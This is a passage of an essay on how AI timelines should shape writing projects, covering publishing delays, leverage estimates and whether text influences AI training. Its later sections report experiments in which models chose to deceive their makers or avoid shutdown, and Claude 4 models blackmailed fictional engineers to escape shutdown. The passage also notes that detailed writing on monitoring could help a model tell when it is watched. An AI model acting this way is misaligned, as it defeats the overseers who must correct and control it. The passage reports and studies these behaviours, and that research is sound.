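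The best choice of project depends on the forecast, and forecasts have changed since Ord wrote. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 if nobody slows down. At the middle of that range, even a one-year project loses half its expected value. If the chance of arrival within five years were 80 per cent (an invented figure), the book would keep a fifth of its expected value, so it would have to be 2.5 times as valuable as the short project to match it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, by contrast, gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 8 per cent over five years, and the author could almost ignore the deadline.

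So she may not have to settle the argument about timelines before choosing. If she thinks her book would do five times as much good per hour as her essays, she should write it whichever of these forecasts she accepts. If she thinks it would do 1.5 times as much, she should write it if she accepts Ord's forecast and drop it if she accepts Kokotajlo's.

The rule also affects what goes into the book. Only deadlines after its lead time count, so she should write for the world as it will be if the deadline is more than five years away. Ord sketches such a world in 2035. The American president would be the one after next, a burst bubble might have put some of today's leading AI companies out of business, China might lead in chips, and unemployment might be in double digits. He would therefore put less effort into plans that fit only present conditions and spend less time following the daily news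 about who is ahead. A chapter on the policies of today's AI companies is a poor use of a book, though the same material might make a good essay.

### When late work is still worth something

So far we have assumed that a late book is worthless, which is too harsh in some cases. If the transition takes ten years, a book published after it begins may still reach legislators before they vote on property rights for digital beings. But if an AI system has already written a better book, hers may add almost nothing.

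To allow for this, she can multiply the chance of being late by the share of its value that late work keeps, and add the result to the chance of finishing on time. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the book has a 50 per cent chance of being late. If late work keeps a quarter of its value, the book's expected value is 50 per cent plus a quarter of the other 50 per cent, or 62.5 per cent of its value if finished on time. The short project gains less from this adjustment because it is less likely to be late.

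| Share of value that late work keeps | Book against short project, Ord's forecast | Book against short project, Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 times | 1.8 times |
| A quarter | 1.18 times | 1.48 times |
| Half | 1.11 times | 1.27 times |
| All | 1 | 1 |

If late work keeps half its value, the book only needs to be about 25% better than the short project, even on Kokotajlo's forecast. Someone who expects a slow takeoff and laws that can be corrected later can therefore accept Kokotajlo's dates and still write books. But people who expect AI soonest often expect the fastest takeoffs, and a fast takeoff leaves late work with very little value.

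### How long publishing takes

An author who wants to be early has to know how long each kind of publication takes. Much of Ord's five years is spent waiting, first for a publisher and then for readers.

Academic journals are faster. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer reviewed journals*, sampled 2,700 papers in 135 journals. The average delay was 9 months in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. Most of the variation in time to acceptance was between papers in the same journal, so an author who chooses a journal with a short average time to acceptance may still wait a long time.

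*Scientific Utopia* (2012) reports that 39 papers took an average of 677 days, with a median of 564, to go from first submission to any journal to print. Publication delays are usually measured from submission to the journal that finally accepts the paper, which leaves out the time spent on earlier rejections. The sample is small, but counting from the first submission is the right method for somebody working to a deadline, since a rejected paper is no use to anyone until another journal publishes it.

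Journals have become a little quicker. *Publishing Fast or Slow* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024) reports that economists submitting to 12 large publishers wait about seven months for acceptance, compared with about two months in biochemistry. The wait in economics has fallen by nearly two months in the last 12 years, excluding the publisher MDPI. At that rate, economics will catch up with biochemistry in a little over 20 years, which is after Ord's median date for transformative AI.

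Authors cause some of the delay themselves. According to a World Bank blog post, an economics paper around the median spent roughly a year with editors and referees and another year with its authors between submission and publication. Papers in the slowest tenth spent more than two years with their authors. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) also attributes much of the lag to authors who are slow to revise. It finds that, at the top journals, papers that go through more rounds of revision are cited more, but slower papers attract no more attention than faster ones with the same number of rounds. An author can therefore save months by revising promptly, apparently without losing anything.

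She can also avoid most of the wait by posting a preprint, a version put online before journal review. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) found median journal delays of five to eight months in biology and library science, and describes papers as mostly "just waiting to be read" during that time. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) similarly calls much of the delay pure overhead, such as the time editors spend looking for referees. It argues for an alternative to journals, so it may overstate their faults, but its complaint about referees is a familiar one.

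The table applies the rule to four kinds of publication. It assumes two months to write an essay and six to write an article, followed by four to six months for people to read it. The percentages come from linear interpolation between the dates that Ord and Kokotajlo give.

| Publication | Lead time | Share kept, Ord's forecast | Share kept, Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 6 months | 98% | 95% |
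| Article in a fast field (9 months' delay) | 21 months | 94% | 82% |
| Article in economics (18 months' delay) | 30 months | 92% | 75% |
| Book | 5 years | 80% | about 50% |

Journal delays hardly matter on Ord's forecast, but on Kokotajlo's they reduce the value of the economics article by a quarter. The researcher can avoid most of that loss by posting the article as a preprint the same day she sends it to a journal. Only the journal's approval then comes late, and it may be worth waiting for if she needs to reach officials who don't trust unreviewed work.

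Writing about AI also goes out of date while it awaits publication. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated how old the newest AI system in each of 40 studies was when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. Iacono hand-picked the studies for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field. Preprints can also be out of date. In three that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest systems tested were between 455 and 722 days old.

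Slow journals only partly explain why papers on language models are out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in 18,574 papers with the best available at the time of the test, before any journal could cause a delay. The median paper's model was behind by somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates, and the gap was about a third as large in the 746 papers that stated one. Even that smaller gap means some researchers lose time before they start writing.

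Iacono distinguishes between the age of a model and the age of a claim, which is useful to anyone planning a book. A claim about what AI can do now may be wrong after the next release, whereas a finding about how much students trust a machine, or how a hospital organises its work, can stay true much longer. Nobody has tested whether this distinction predicts how long claims stay true, but it suggests a sensible plan. The author could put what she knows about current systems into essays and save the argument about copied beings for the book, since it doesn't depend on the latest model.

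### Why an early deadline may deserve extra weight

So far we have assumed that an hour of work does the same good whenever the deadline falls. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that an hour does more good if the deadline is early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. In a note added to his 2014 essay, Ord says that this "can be a large effect".

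Suppose ten scholars now work on legal protection for digital beings, and their number grows by 30 per cent a year. The field will have done about 40 person-years of work if the deadline comes in three years, and about 740 if it comes in twelve. One more person-year would add 2.5 per cent to the first total and about 0.14 per cent to the second.

How much the deadline matters depends on how quickly the returns to work diminish. When people have no idea how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt thinks that their chance of solving it rises by about the same amount each time the total work doubles. For example, increasing the total from 40 to 80 years of work would raise the chance of success as much as increasing it from 740 to 1,480. The value of one more year is therefore inversely proportional to the total, so a year of work is worth nearly 19 times as much if an early deadline leaves the total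 at 40 years than if a later one lets it reach 740.

Now suppose the early deadline has a 10 per cent chance and the late one 90 per cent. The table compares a year of work that is useful only if the deadline is early with a year of work that is useful only if it is late.

| How the value of one more year falls as total work grows | Value if the deadline is early, relative to late | The same, after weighting by the chances |
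|---|---|---|
| It doesn't fall | 1 | 0.11 |
| In proportion to the square root of the total | 4.3 | 0.48 |
| In proportion to the total (Cotton-Barratt's assumption) | 18.6 | 2.1 |

On Cotton-Barratt's assumption, preparing for the early deadline is twice as good as preparing for the late one, although the early deadline is nine times less likely. On the gentler square-root assumption, it is half as good. Cotton-Barratt warns that the result depends on the assumption, and says that anyone with a better idea of a problem's difficulty should use that instead. If protecting digital beings in law takes at least 200 years of work, neither 40 nor 41 years will be enough, and preparing for the early deadline is a waste.

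He compared human-level AI within 20 years of 2015 with human-level AI in the 50 years after that, using median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI. They thought present work on the early case was 1.5 times as well aimed, since people see near problems more clearly. They expected the late case to receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives 3.3, so he concluded that extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable.

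The estimates varied widely. Taking the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives about 150. Most of the answers came from only five people who had not discussed them.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, so that a 1 per cent boost today is still a 1 per cent boost when the deadline comes. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have done so far, not on the total at the end. His colleagues' median guess was that the late case had received three times as much work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded only that neither case was hundreds of times more important than the other and that people were perhaps neglecting the early one.

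For the book, the first model makes a bigger difference than the survival probability. In the example of the ten scholars, if an hour of work is worth 18.6 when the deadline is three years away and 1 when it is twelve, an essay that is out within a year is worth 0.1 × 18.6 + 0.9 × 1, or about 2.8. The book misses the early deadline and is worth 0.9. It therefore has to be about three times as valuable as the essay to be worth choosing, compared with only 1.1 times under equal leverage. Ord's figure of 80 per cent leaves this out, as he more or less admits when he says that the present neglect of AI safety and governance adds a further multiplier to work done now, and that in some cases this multiplier outweighs the chance of being late.

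But which scenarios are neglected can change. Ord thinks that people already working on the AI transition hedge strongly against an early date, and that some may be betting on it rather than hedging. If he is right, the diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt cited in favour of work on early scenarios now favour work on late ones, at least in that community. (Ord would like governments and academics to hedge more.) So the author has to look at what others in her field are doing. If a dozen people are rushing out essays on digital beings for 2028 and nobody is writing the book for 2035, her time is probably better spent on the book.

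### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published in January, tries to estimate how leverage changes with the date. It leaves aside how likely each date is, so it supplies only one of the two factors in the rule. It considers three dates by which AI might do all AI research:

- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, through rapid improvements in software. The world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on advanced AI. The people who care about AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend it well.
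- **By the end of 2035.** The leader is probably still American, though perhaps a different company, and there is a substantial chance that it is Chinese. Governments and firms have had a decade to get used to AI, and the takeoff is probably slower.
- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI runs through the whole economy, and researchers have had twenty years to work out what to do. The takeoff is probably slower again.

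The note divides useful work into two kinds. Work with *takeover impact* makes it less likely that AI seizes control from people. Work with *trajectory impact* makes the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a coup or improving public reasoning. Each kind of work is worth more the better the other goes. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, and the future would then be 40 per cent as good as it could be. Adding one percentage point to the chance raises the expected value of the future by 0.4 points, and adding one point to the quality raises it by 0.7.

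People who urge everyone to prepare for short timelines often look only at how much takeover risk they can remove. The note is about how good the future would be if AI doesn't take over. Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, each guessed the chance, in that case, of avoiding four ways the future could fall far short of the best. The table gives Mia's guess, then Will's.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
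|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered plagues | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| power going to enough people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| those people thinking clearly and striking good bargains with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
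| Value of the future (as the note gives it) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. On these numbers, a future that begins with automation in 2035 is worth 30 to 50 per cent more than one that begins in 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more than one that begins in 2045. The 2027 future is worth less mostly because a sudden takeoff would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 future mostly because China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

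These estimates are very weak. Mia calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure of his guesses in the fourth row. Both say they could easily have ranked the short timeline highest with a slightly different model or on a different day. Before the exercise, they had expected the longest timelines to rank highest. Mia's estimates of the future's value are three to five times Will's, depending on the date, mainly because Will thinks very few people have good enough values. The arithmetic also seems to contain an error. Mia's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would cut the advantage she gives 2035 over 2045 from 93 to 75 per cent.

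Mia's low score for the 2045 scenario depends heavily on one judgement about China. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50 per cent if China gains a decisive lead late in the period, and at 7 per cent if the United States does. If she gave both countries the American figure, her estimate of the chance of avoiding such an outcome would be about 94 per cent instead of 75. Readers who are less sure than she is about American institutions twenty years from now have little reason to rely on the low score.

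The note's more useful contribution is a break-even point. Someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario instead only if she could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 points, on Mia's numbers, or 1.5 on Will's. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this threshold, because good people are scarcer than money on short timelines. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. With more time, they could fund new organisations and later perhaps hire thousands of AI researchers. The note concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if automation comes in 2 to 10 years, with direct work best towards the start of that range and funding towards the end.

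For work on improving the future, it tentatively favours timelines of 10 years or more, mainly because takeover is less likely if people have had longer to prepare and the takeoff is slower. Improvements are then less likely to go to waste. It leaves open whether those improvements will be easier or harder to make later.

The note's advice to relax about work of the second kind may not apply to a book on digital beings, even though most of such a book is work of that kind. According to the note, people in AI safety currently have unusual influence over the leading companies, and unusual concerns, such as the moral status of AI systems, are more likely to get a hearing if AI comes soon.

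Using Forethought's conclusions in the rule changes what a long project has to achieve. The example below gives the three dates chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and assumes that a short project is ready for all of them while the book misses the first. The leverage figures are invented, but they rise or fall with time as suggested in the note.

| Kind of work | Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045 | Short project | Book | How valuable the book must be |
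|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work against takeover | 3, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| Equal leverage at every date | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| Improving the future | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |

Two authors with the same timeline can therefore reasonably make different choices. Someone writing about how to stop an AI takeover should be much more reluctant to start a book than someone writing about how to divide up the stars.

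### Whether work for an early deadline carries over

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with many of Ord's points in an online discussion of the essay, but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. By his estimates, a book with a five-year lead time keeps half its value, as it does by Kokotajlo's.

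Greenblatt claims that work aimed at short timelines transfers well to long ones, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. If this is right, people who prepare for an early deadline lose less by being wrong than people who prepare for a late one. Suppose work aimed at an early deadline keeps 70 per cent of its value if the deadline turns out to be late, and work aimed at a late one keeps 30 per cent if it turns out to be early. Then aiming early is better whenever the chance of an early deadline is above 30 per cent. If both kinds of work transferred equally well, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

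Greenblatt offered this as an expectation, without evidence, and it is more plausible for some kinds of work than others. A method for detecting whether an AI system is lying, developed in a hurry for the models of 2027, may well be useful on the models of 2035, but talking points written for the present Congress will not be useful by then. Forethought agrees that work for short timelines builds up a research community that could go on to other problems, but it adds that delaying work for long timelines sometimes causes a loss. For example, a student whom nobody recruits in 2027 will not be a senior official in 2045.

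The objection he found most persuasive was that much of the work should go into making the future better, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. This is close to Forethought's view. He didn't accept either claim, but said he was very uncertain.

Another commenter complained that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve them if timelines are short. The author can at least ask, before she begins, who would use her work if the deadline were two years away. She can then start with the part those people would use.

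In her case that probably means publishing the main arguments as essays and turning them into a book afterwards. Suppose the essays carry 30 per cent of the book's value and take effect in a year, while the book adds the other 70 per cent after five. On Kokotajlo's forecast she can then expect about 62 per cent of the total value, compared with 50 per cent if she saves everything for the book. On Ord's she can expect 86 per cent instead of 80. Even if the essays delay the book by a year, she still does better on both forecasts, at about 56 and 83 per cent. The plan would fail only if publishers refused a book whose best ideas were already online, or if she kept writing essays and never finished the book.

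## Does publishing before the deadline change what happens?

The author can publish her essays on digital beings well before the deadline and still change nothing. Most essays have few readers, and most of those readers do what they would have done anyway. All the lead-time calculations assume that work published early enough has some effect.

Publishing before the deadline could change what happens in four ways. A text might persuade someone powerful to make a different decision. It might draw people into a field. It might provide a concept or plan that people use in a crisis, when they have no time to invent one. And if AI companies train their systems on it, it might change how those systems behave.

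It is hard to tell whether any of this has happened, because we rarely know what readers would have done without the text. Suppose 200 researchers say a book brought them into a field, but 150 of them would have entered it three years later anyway. Bringing those 150 in early adds 450 years of work, whether the deadline is five or thirty years away. The other 50, who would not have entered the field without the book, add 1,500 years if the deadline is thirty years away but only 250 if it is five. When little time is left, most of a book's effect may come from bringing people in sooner who would have come anyway.

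### Four warnings and their readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had powerful readers within months. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog the following February. They helped found OpenAI in December 2015, but we don't know that OpenAI exists because of the book. Musk had already invested in the AI company DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on the technology, and he and Altman might have started a rival to it even if the book had never been written. The growth of AI safety as a field is just as hard to credit to one book, since AI was improving quickly at the time and giving people other reasons to worry.

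The main evidence that Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had an effect is his own testimony, in *Broad Timelines*, that it inspired readers to work on the biggest risks. There is no reason to doubt this, but he doesn't meet the readers who went into unrelated work, and some of those he does meet would have found the field through another book. It is easier to show that people use the book's estimates, since Thorstad, a critic, takes his figures for existential risk from Ord, but nobody can show that the book has reduced any of the risks.

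Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024. He argued that AGI could well arrive by 2027, that the American government would end up running the effort to build it, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Ivanka Trump recommended the essays on social media that autumn. In November a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The essays may not have influenced that recommendation, since Washington was preoccupied with Chinese competition long before he wrote them. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund of the same name, which attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from investors who seem to have taken his forecast seriously.

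*AI 2027* (2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence within a year. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it had to, Vance worried that China wouldn't pause. The warning had reached an official who could act on it, but he drew at least one conclusion that its authors would not have wanted.

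Researchers have also used *AI 2027* in their own work. An experiment described below took some of its test questions from the scenario, including one about an AI that designs its successor to be loyal to itself. Ord writes that if transformative AI came within two years, he would bet on "something like the AI 2027 story", a shorthand his readers understand without a long explanation.

Shared concepts of this kind may be the most common effect of foresight work. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Dafoe did much more than write, so Ord's account is evidence for the value of founding a field rather than of publishing in particular. But someone has to write down a field's name and a list of its questions before anyone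 can join it.

The economist Milton Friedman thought that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" for delaying superintelligence is meant to be one of those ideas. No one can test such a plan in advance, and most will never be used. Publishing one is still a reasonable bet, because a plan takes little effort to keep, and officials with a week to act will not design an inspection system for data centres from scratch.

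### How AI 2027 aged

Authors whose forecast proves badly wrong may lose their readers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had to trade plausibility against detail. A specific story is less likely to come true as a whole than a vague one, but it gives people something to check and disagree with. They set the scenario's overall pace close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

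In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own forecast. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that, overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The group later revised this to about 75 per cent.

The results behind the average vary widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was well behind the prediction. In a reply on Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading explains that this low score came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, rather than from slow growth afterwards.

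Whether the length of coding tasks that AI could do grew as fast as forecast depends on which version of the forecast we grade. It grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The scenario's takeoff takes up the year 2027. If everything had continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 75 per cent, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so in early 2026 they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they again thought that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, so anyone who had dismissed the scenario in January for running late would have had to reconsider.

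AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. AI agents appeared in mid-2025, impressive but unreliable, and coding agents became more useful than personal assistants. The leading American company was up to two months ahead in the race, rather than the three to nine months the scenario predicted. AI Futures Project admits that some predictions were easy, such as the one about companies writing specifications for their models, which was already true when the scenario came out.

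Authors who grade their own work have an incentive to be generous. One reader asked how they could grade the size of the leader's advantage without naming the leader, and complained that "frequently" was too vague a description of how often companies update their models. But the numbers are public, and 65 per cent is a modest figure.

Kokotajlo had already published a forecast in 2021, a blog post about what AI would be like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that "He got it all right", then lists some things he got wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. His record is impressive, though people mostly look up old forecasts that turned out well. It is also a large part of why people paid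 attention to *AI 2027*.

Ord points out that many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. He expects some people to dismiss everyone involved if 2027 passes without incident.

### Writing for AI readers

A text that no human decision-maker reads may still reach the AI systems that decision-makers consult. In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that much of the value of writing now comes from getting it into the text that companies use to train language models, which he calls "writing yourself into the future". This takes him little effort, and the companies all compete to make models that know more about him and suit him better. Early text might matter especially if later models learn largely from earlier models' output, because a small initial influence could persist.

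His evidence is partly personal. Models can identify his anonymous comments, and some apparently produce a mentor character called "Gwern" when a conversation turns to what it is like to be a language model. Another writer traces this character to his early essays on GPT-3. But he has published an enormous amount over many years, so this is weak evidence of what one essay would do.

The economist Tyler Cowen passed on the argument in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024) and then made his own version of it in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025). He says there that he uses language models at least ten times as much as Google. If others do the same, even a slight change in a model's answers on a subject will reach a great many people. He also conjectures that models may favour writers who treat them as important, as scholars tend to cite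 those who cite them, and he thinks writing for AI offers the best chance of intellectual immortality.

The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reported on both men, and Scott Alexander replied to it in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He doesn't object to helping AI systems learn what he knows. He counts it as good work when a model refers someone to one of his posts. But he expects this to last only a few years, until AI can review the evidence equally well without him, which is the redundancy that worried Bostrom.

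Alexander is more doubtful that arguments will change what AI systems believe. If he wrote a good case for atheism, companies would probably train their models to be neutral about religion anyway. If they didn't, and a model took something like an average of everything it had read, his essay would barely change the result, because so much else has been written about God. If a superintelligence thought the question through for itself, it would soon get far beyond anything he could tell it. So the essay matters only if the AI is clever enough to prefer a good argument to a million bad ones but couldn't have thought of it unaided. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would lead to that.

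His example is unusually unfavourable. There are thousands of years of writing about God and very little about whether a copied mind should get a second vote. An essay on digital beings could be a noticeable share of everything a model has read on the subject. Companies are also less likely to have trained the model to avoid it. And an AI system that advises a parliament in the early part of a transition may be at just the level Alexander describes, able to follow a good argument but unlikely to come up with it. (On the evidence from 2026, choosing which questions to ask is what AI researchers do worst.)

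Alexander's remaining objection is moral. He would like future AI to share his basic values, such as freedom and fairness, but an AI that cares what people think presumably has those already. He does not think he should impose his more particular opinions on people in the year 3000. He once spent half an hour arguing against a well-connected man's plan to train AI on great works of literature and ethics. When the man offered to add a book of Alexander's choice, Alexander couldn't think of one. An author who includes questions, evidence and objections along with her conclusions has less reason to feel uneasy about imposing her opinions.

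### Does text about AI change how AI behaves?

The first controlled test of this came in early 2026, when Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. The models were very small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text, a token being about three-quarters of an English word. This stage, in which a model learns to predict text, is called pretraining, and its final part is called midtraining.

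The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9 per cent of the documents. For a third, they added invented documents in which AI systems behave badly to the ordinary text, about 1 per cent of the total. A fourth was trained with a similar quantity about AI systems that behave well under pressure. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

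Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its makers or avoiding being shut down. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, to test whether the documents also affected the model's choices in situations they didn't cover.

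| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. Extra stories of bad behaviour made the model do slightly worse on the matching questions and no worse on the others. Random answers would score 50 per cent, so the model trained on ordinary text may have been answering partly at random. The second row doesn't show that warnings do harm, because the researchers removed neutral discussion of AI along with the alarming kind.

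Companies train their models further before release to be helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, using several million examples of conversations and preferred answers. The effect shrank but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one that had read ordinary text. The model that had read about well-behaved AI also scored up to four percentage points lower on average in general tests of ability.

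Adding the documents only in a final extra 1 per cent of training, with about a tenth as many tokens of invented text, worked almost as well as adding them earlier. After the further training, the model made misaligned choices 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the documents were added earlier. If this holds for larger models, text written shortly before a model's release could still affect it.

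Anthropic has found something similar in much more capable models. In tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the models' safety training contained almost no examples of this kind of situation, so the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AI does in such stories. They behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

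Anthropic said publicly that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). The experiments don't quite establish that. They show that good stories help, which could be true whatever caused the blackmail. Conversations in which the model gave people thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas worked better than stories, and just 3 million tokens of them brought misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests close to zero.

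In a separate Anthropic experiment, models trained on 41 million tokens about their own specification, and then on examples of following it, behaved better than models trained only on the examples. This was true with either 1,250 or 80,000 examples.

The results from outside Anthropic are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as finding that the effects tended to disappear when OpenAI's models went on to learn reasoning, and that there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

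Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both principles give the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

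They also left two of the charter's rules out of the practice examples. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and the gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone apply them. The tests used an artificial setting, most were run only once, and AI companies may have better methods. Even so, the results suggest that a model picks up tendencies from what it reads, and that a small amount of later training can reverse them.

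Tice and colleagues' main experiment used as much invented text as 40,000 books of 100,000 words (about 130,000 tokens) each, and the late version used as much as nearly 4,000. No philosopher can write that much, but companies can have AI systems write it from a short description. A philosopher's best way to influence AI systems may therefore be to persuade the people who choose the training material, which means writing for human readers. Outsiders can sometimes contribute training text too. Tice and colleagues thank a group called Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI, which they used in some experiments.

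Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* had advised against such a direct approach. He suspects that models learn less from fiction than from non-fiction because they learn to keep its facts separate. For example, they know a great deal about Harry Potter but don't recommend travelling by magic fireplace. He also thinks that they recognize and discount texts written to be self-fulfilling prophecies. Anthropic's stories were plainly fictional and still worked, which counts against the first point, at least for character. A model may keep a story's facts apart from the real world and still pick up ideas about how an AI behaves.

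### When a warning makes things worse

If text can improve AI systems, it can presumably also make them worse. People who worry about AI have written many vivid accounts of AIs deceiving their makers, which later systems could imitate. Tice and colleagues also mention that detailed discussions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching.

Their experiment is only partly reassuring. After the further training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it could better recognise the behaviour it was being trained to avoid. But when they added the stories only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

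Staying silent about the danger to protect the character of AI models would be a poor response, partly because it would keep legislators ignorant of the risk. Removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples, and many of the most effective documents describe an AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it. Writers can therefore discuss the danger and also show what a trustworthy system would do. Companies can leave out the few texts that would help a model evade its monitors, and researchers can keep the most sensitive details off the open web.

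A more serious worry is that publishing might encourage a race. Warning readers that whoever builds superintelligence first may rule the world also tempts some of them to try. Some admirers of *Superintelligence* went on to found an AI company. *Situational Awareness* told Americans that they had to stay ahead of China, and its author then raised money to invest based on his forecast. Vance's answer to Douthat shows how easily a story about a dangerous race can become a reason to speed up.

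One reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Vinge wrote in 1993 that competitive advantage would drive automation forward whatever anyone tried to forbid, and companies can see for themselves that a machine able to do most jobs would be worth a lot of money. This is persuasive about whether the race would happen, but less so about when. If early warnings led to OpenAI being founded two years sooner, that alone used up as much time as Amodei hoped to gain with his slowdown.

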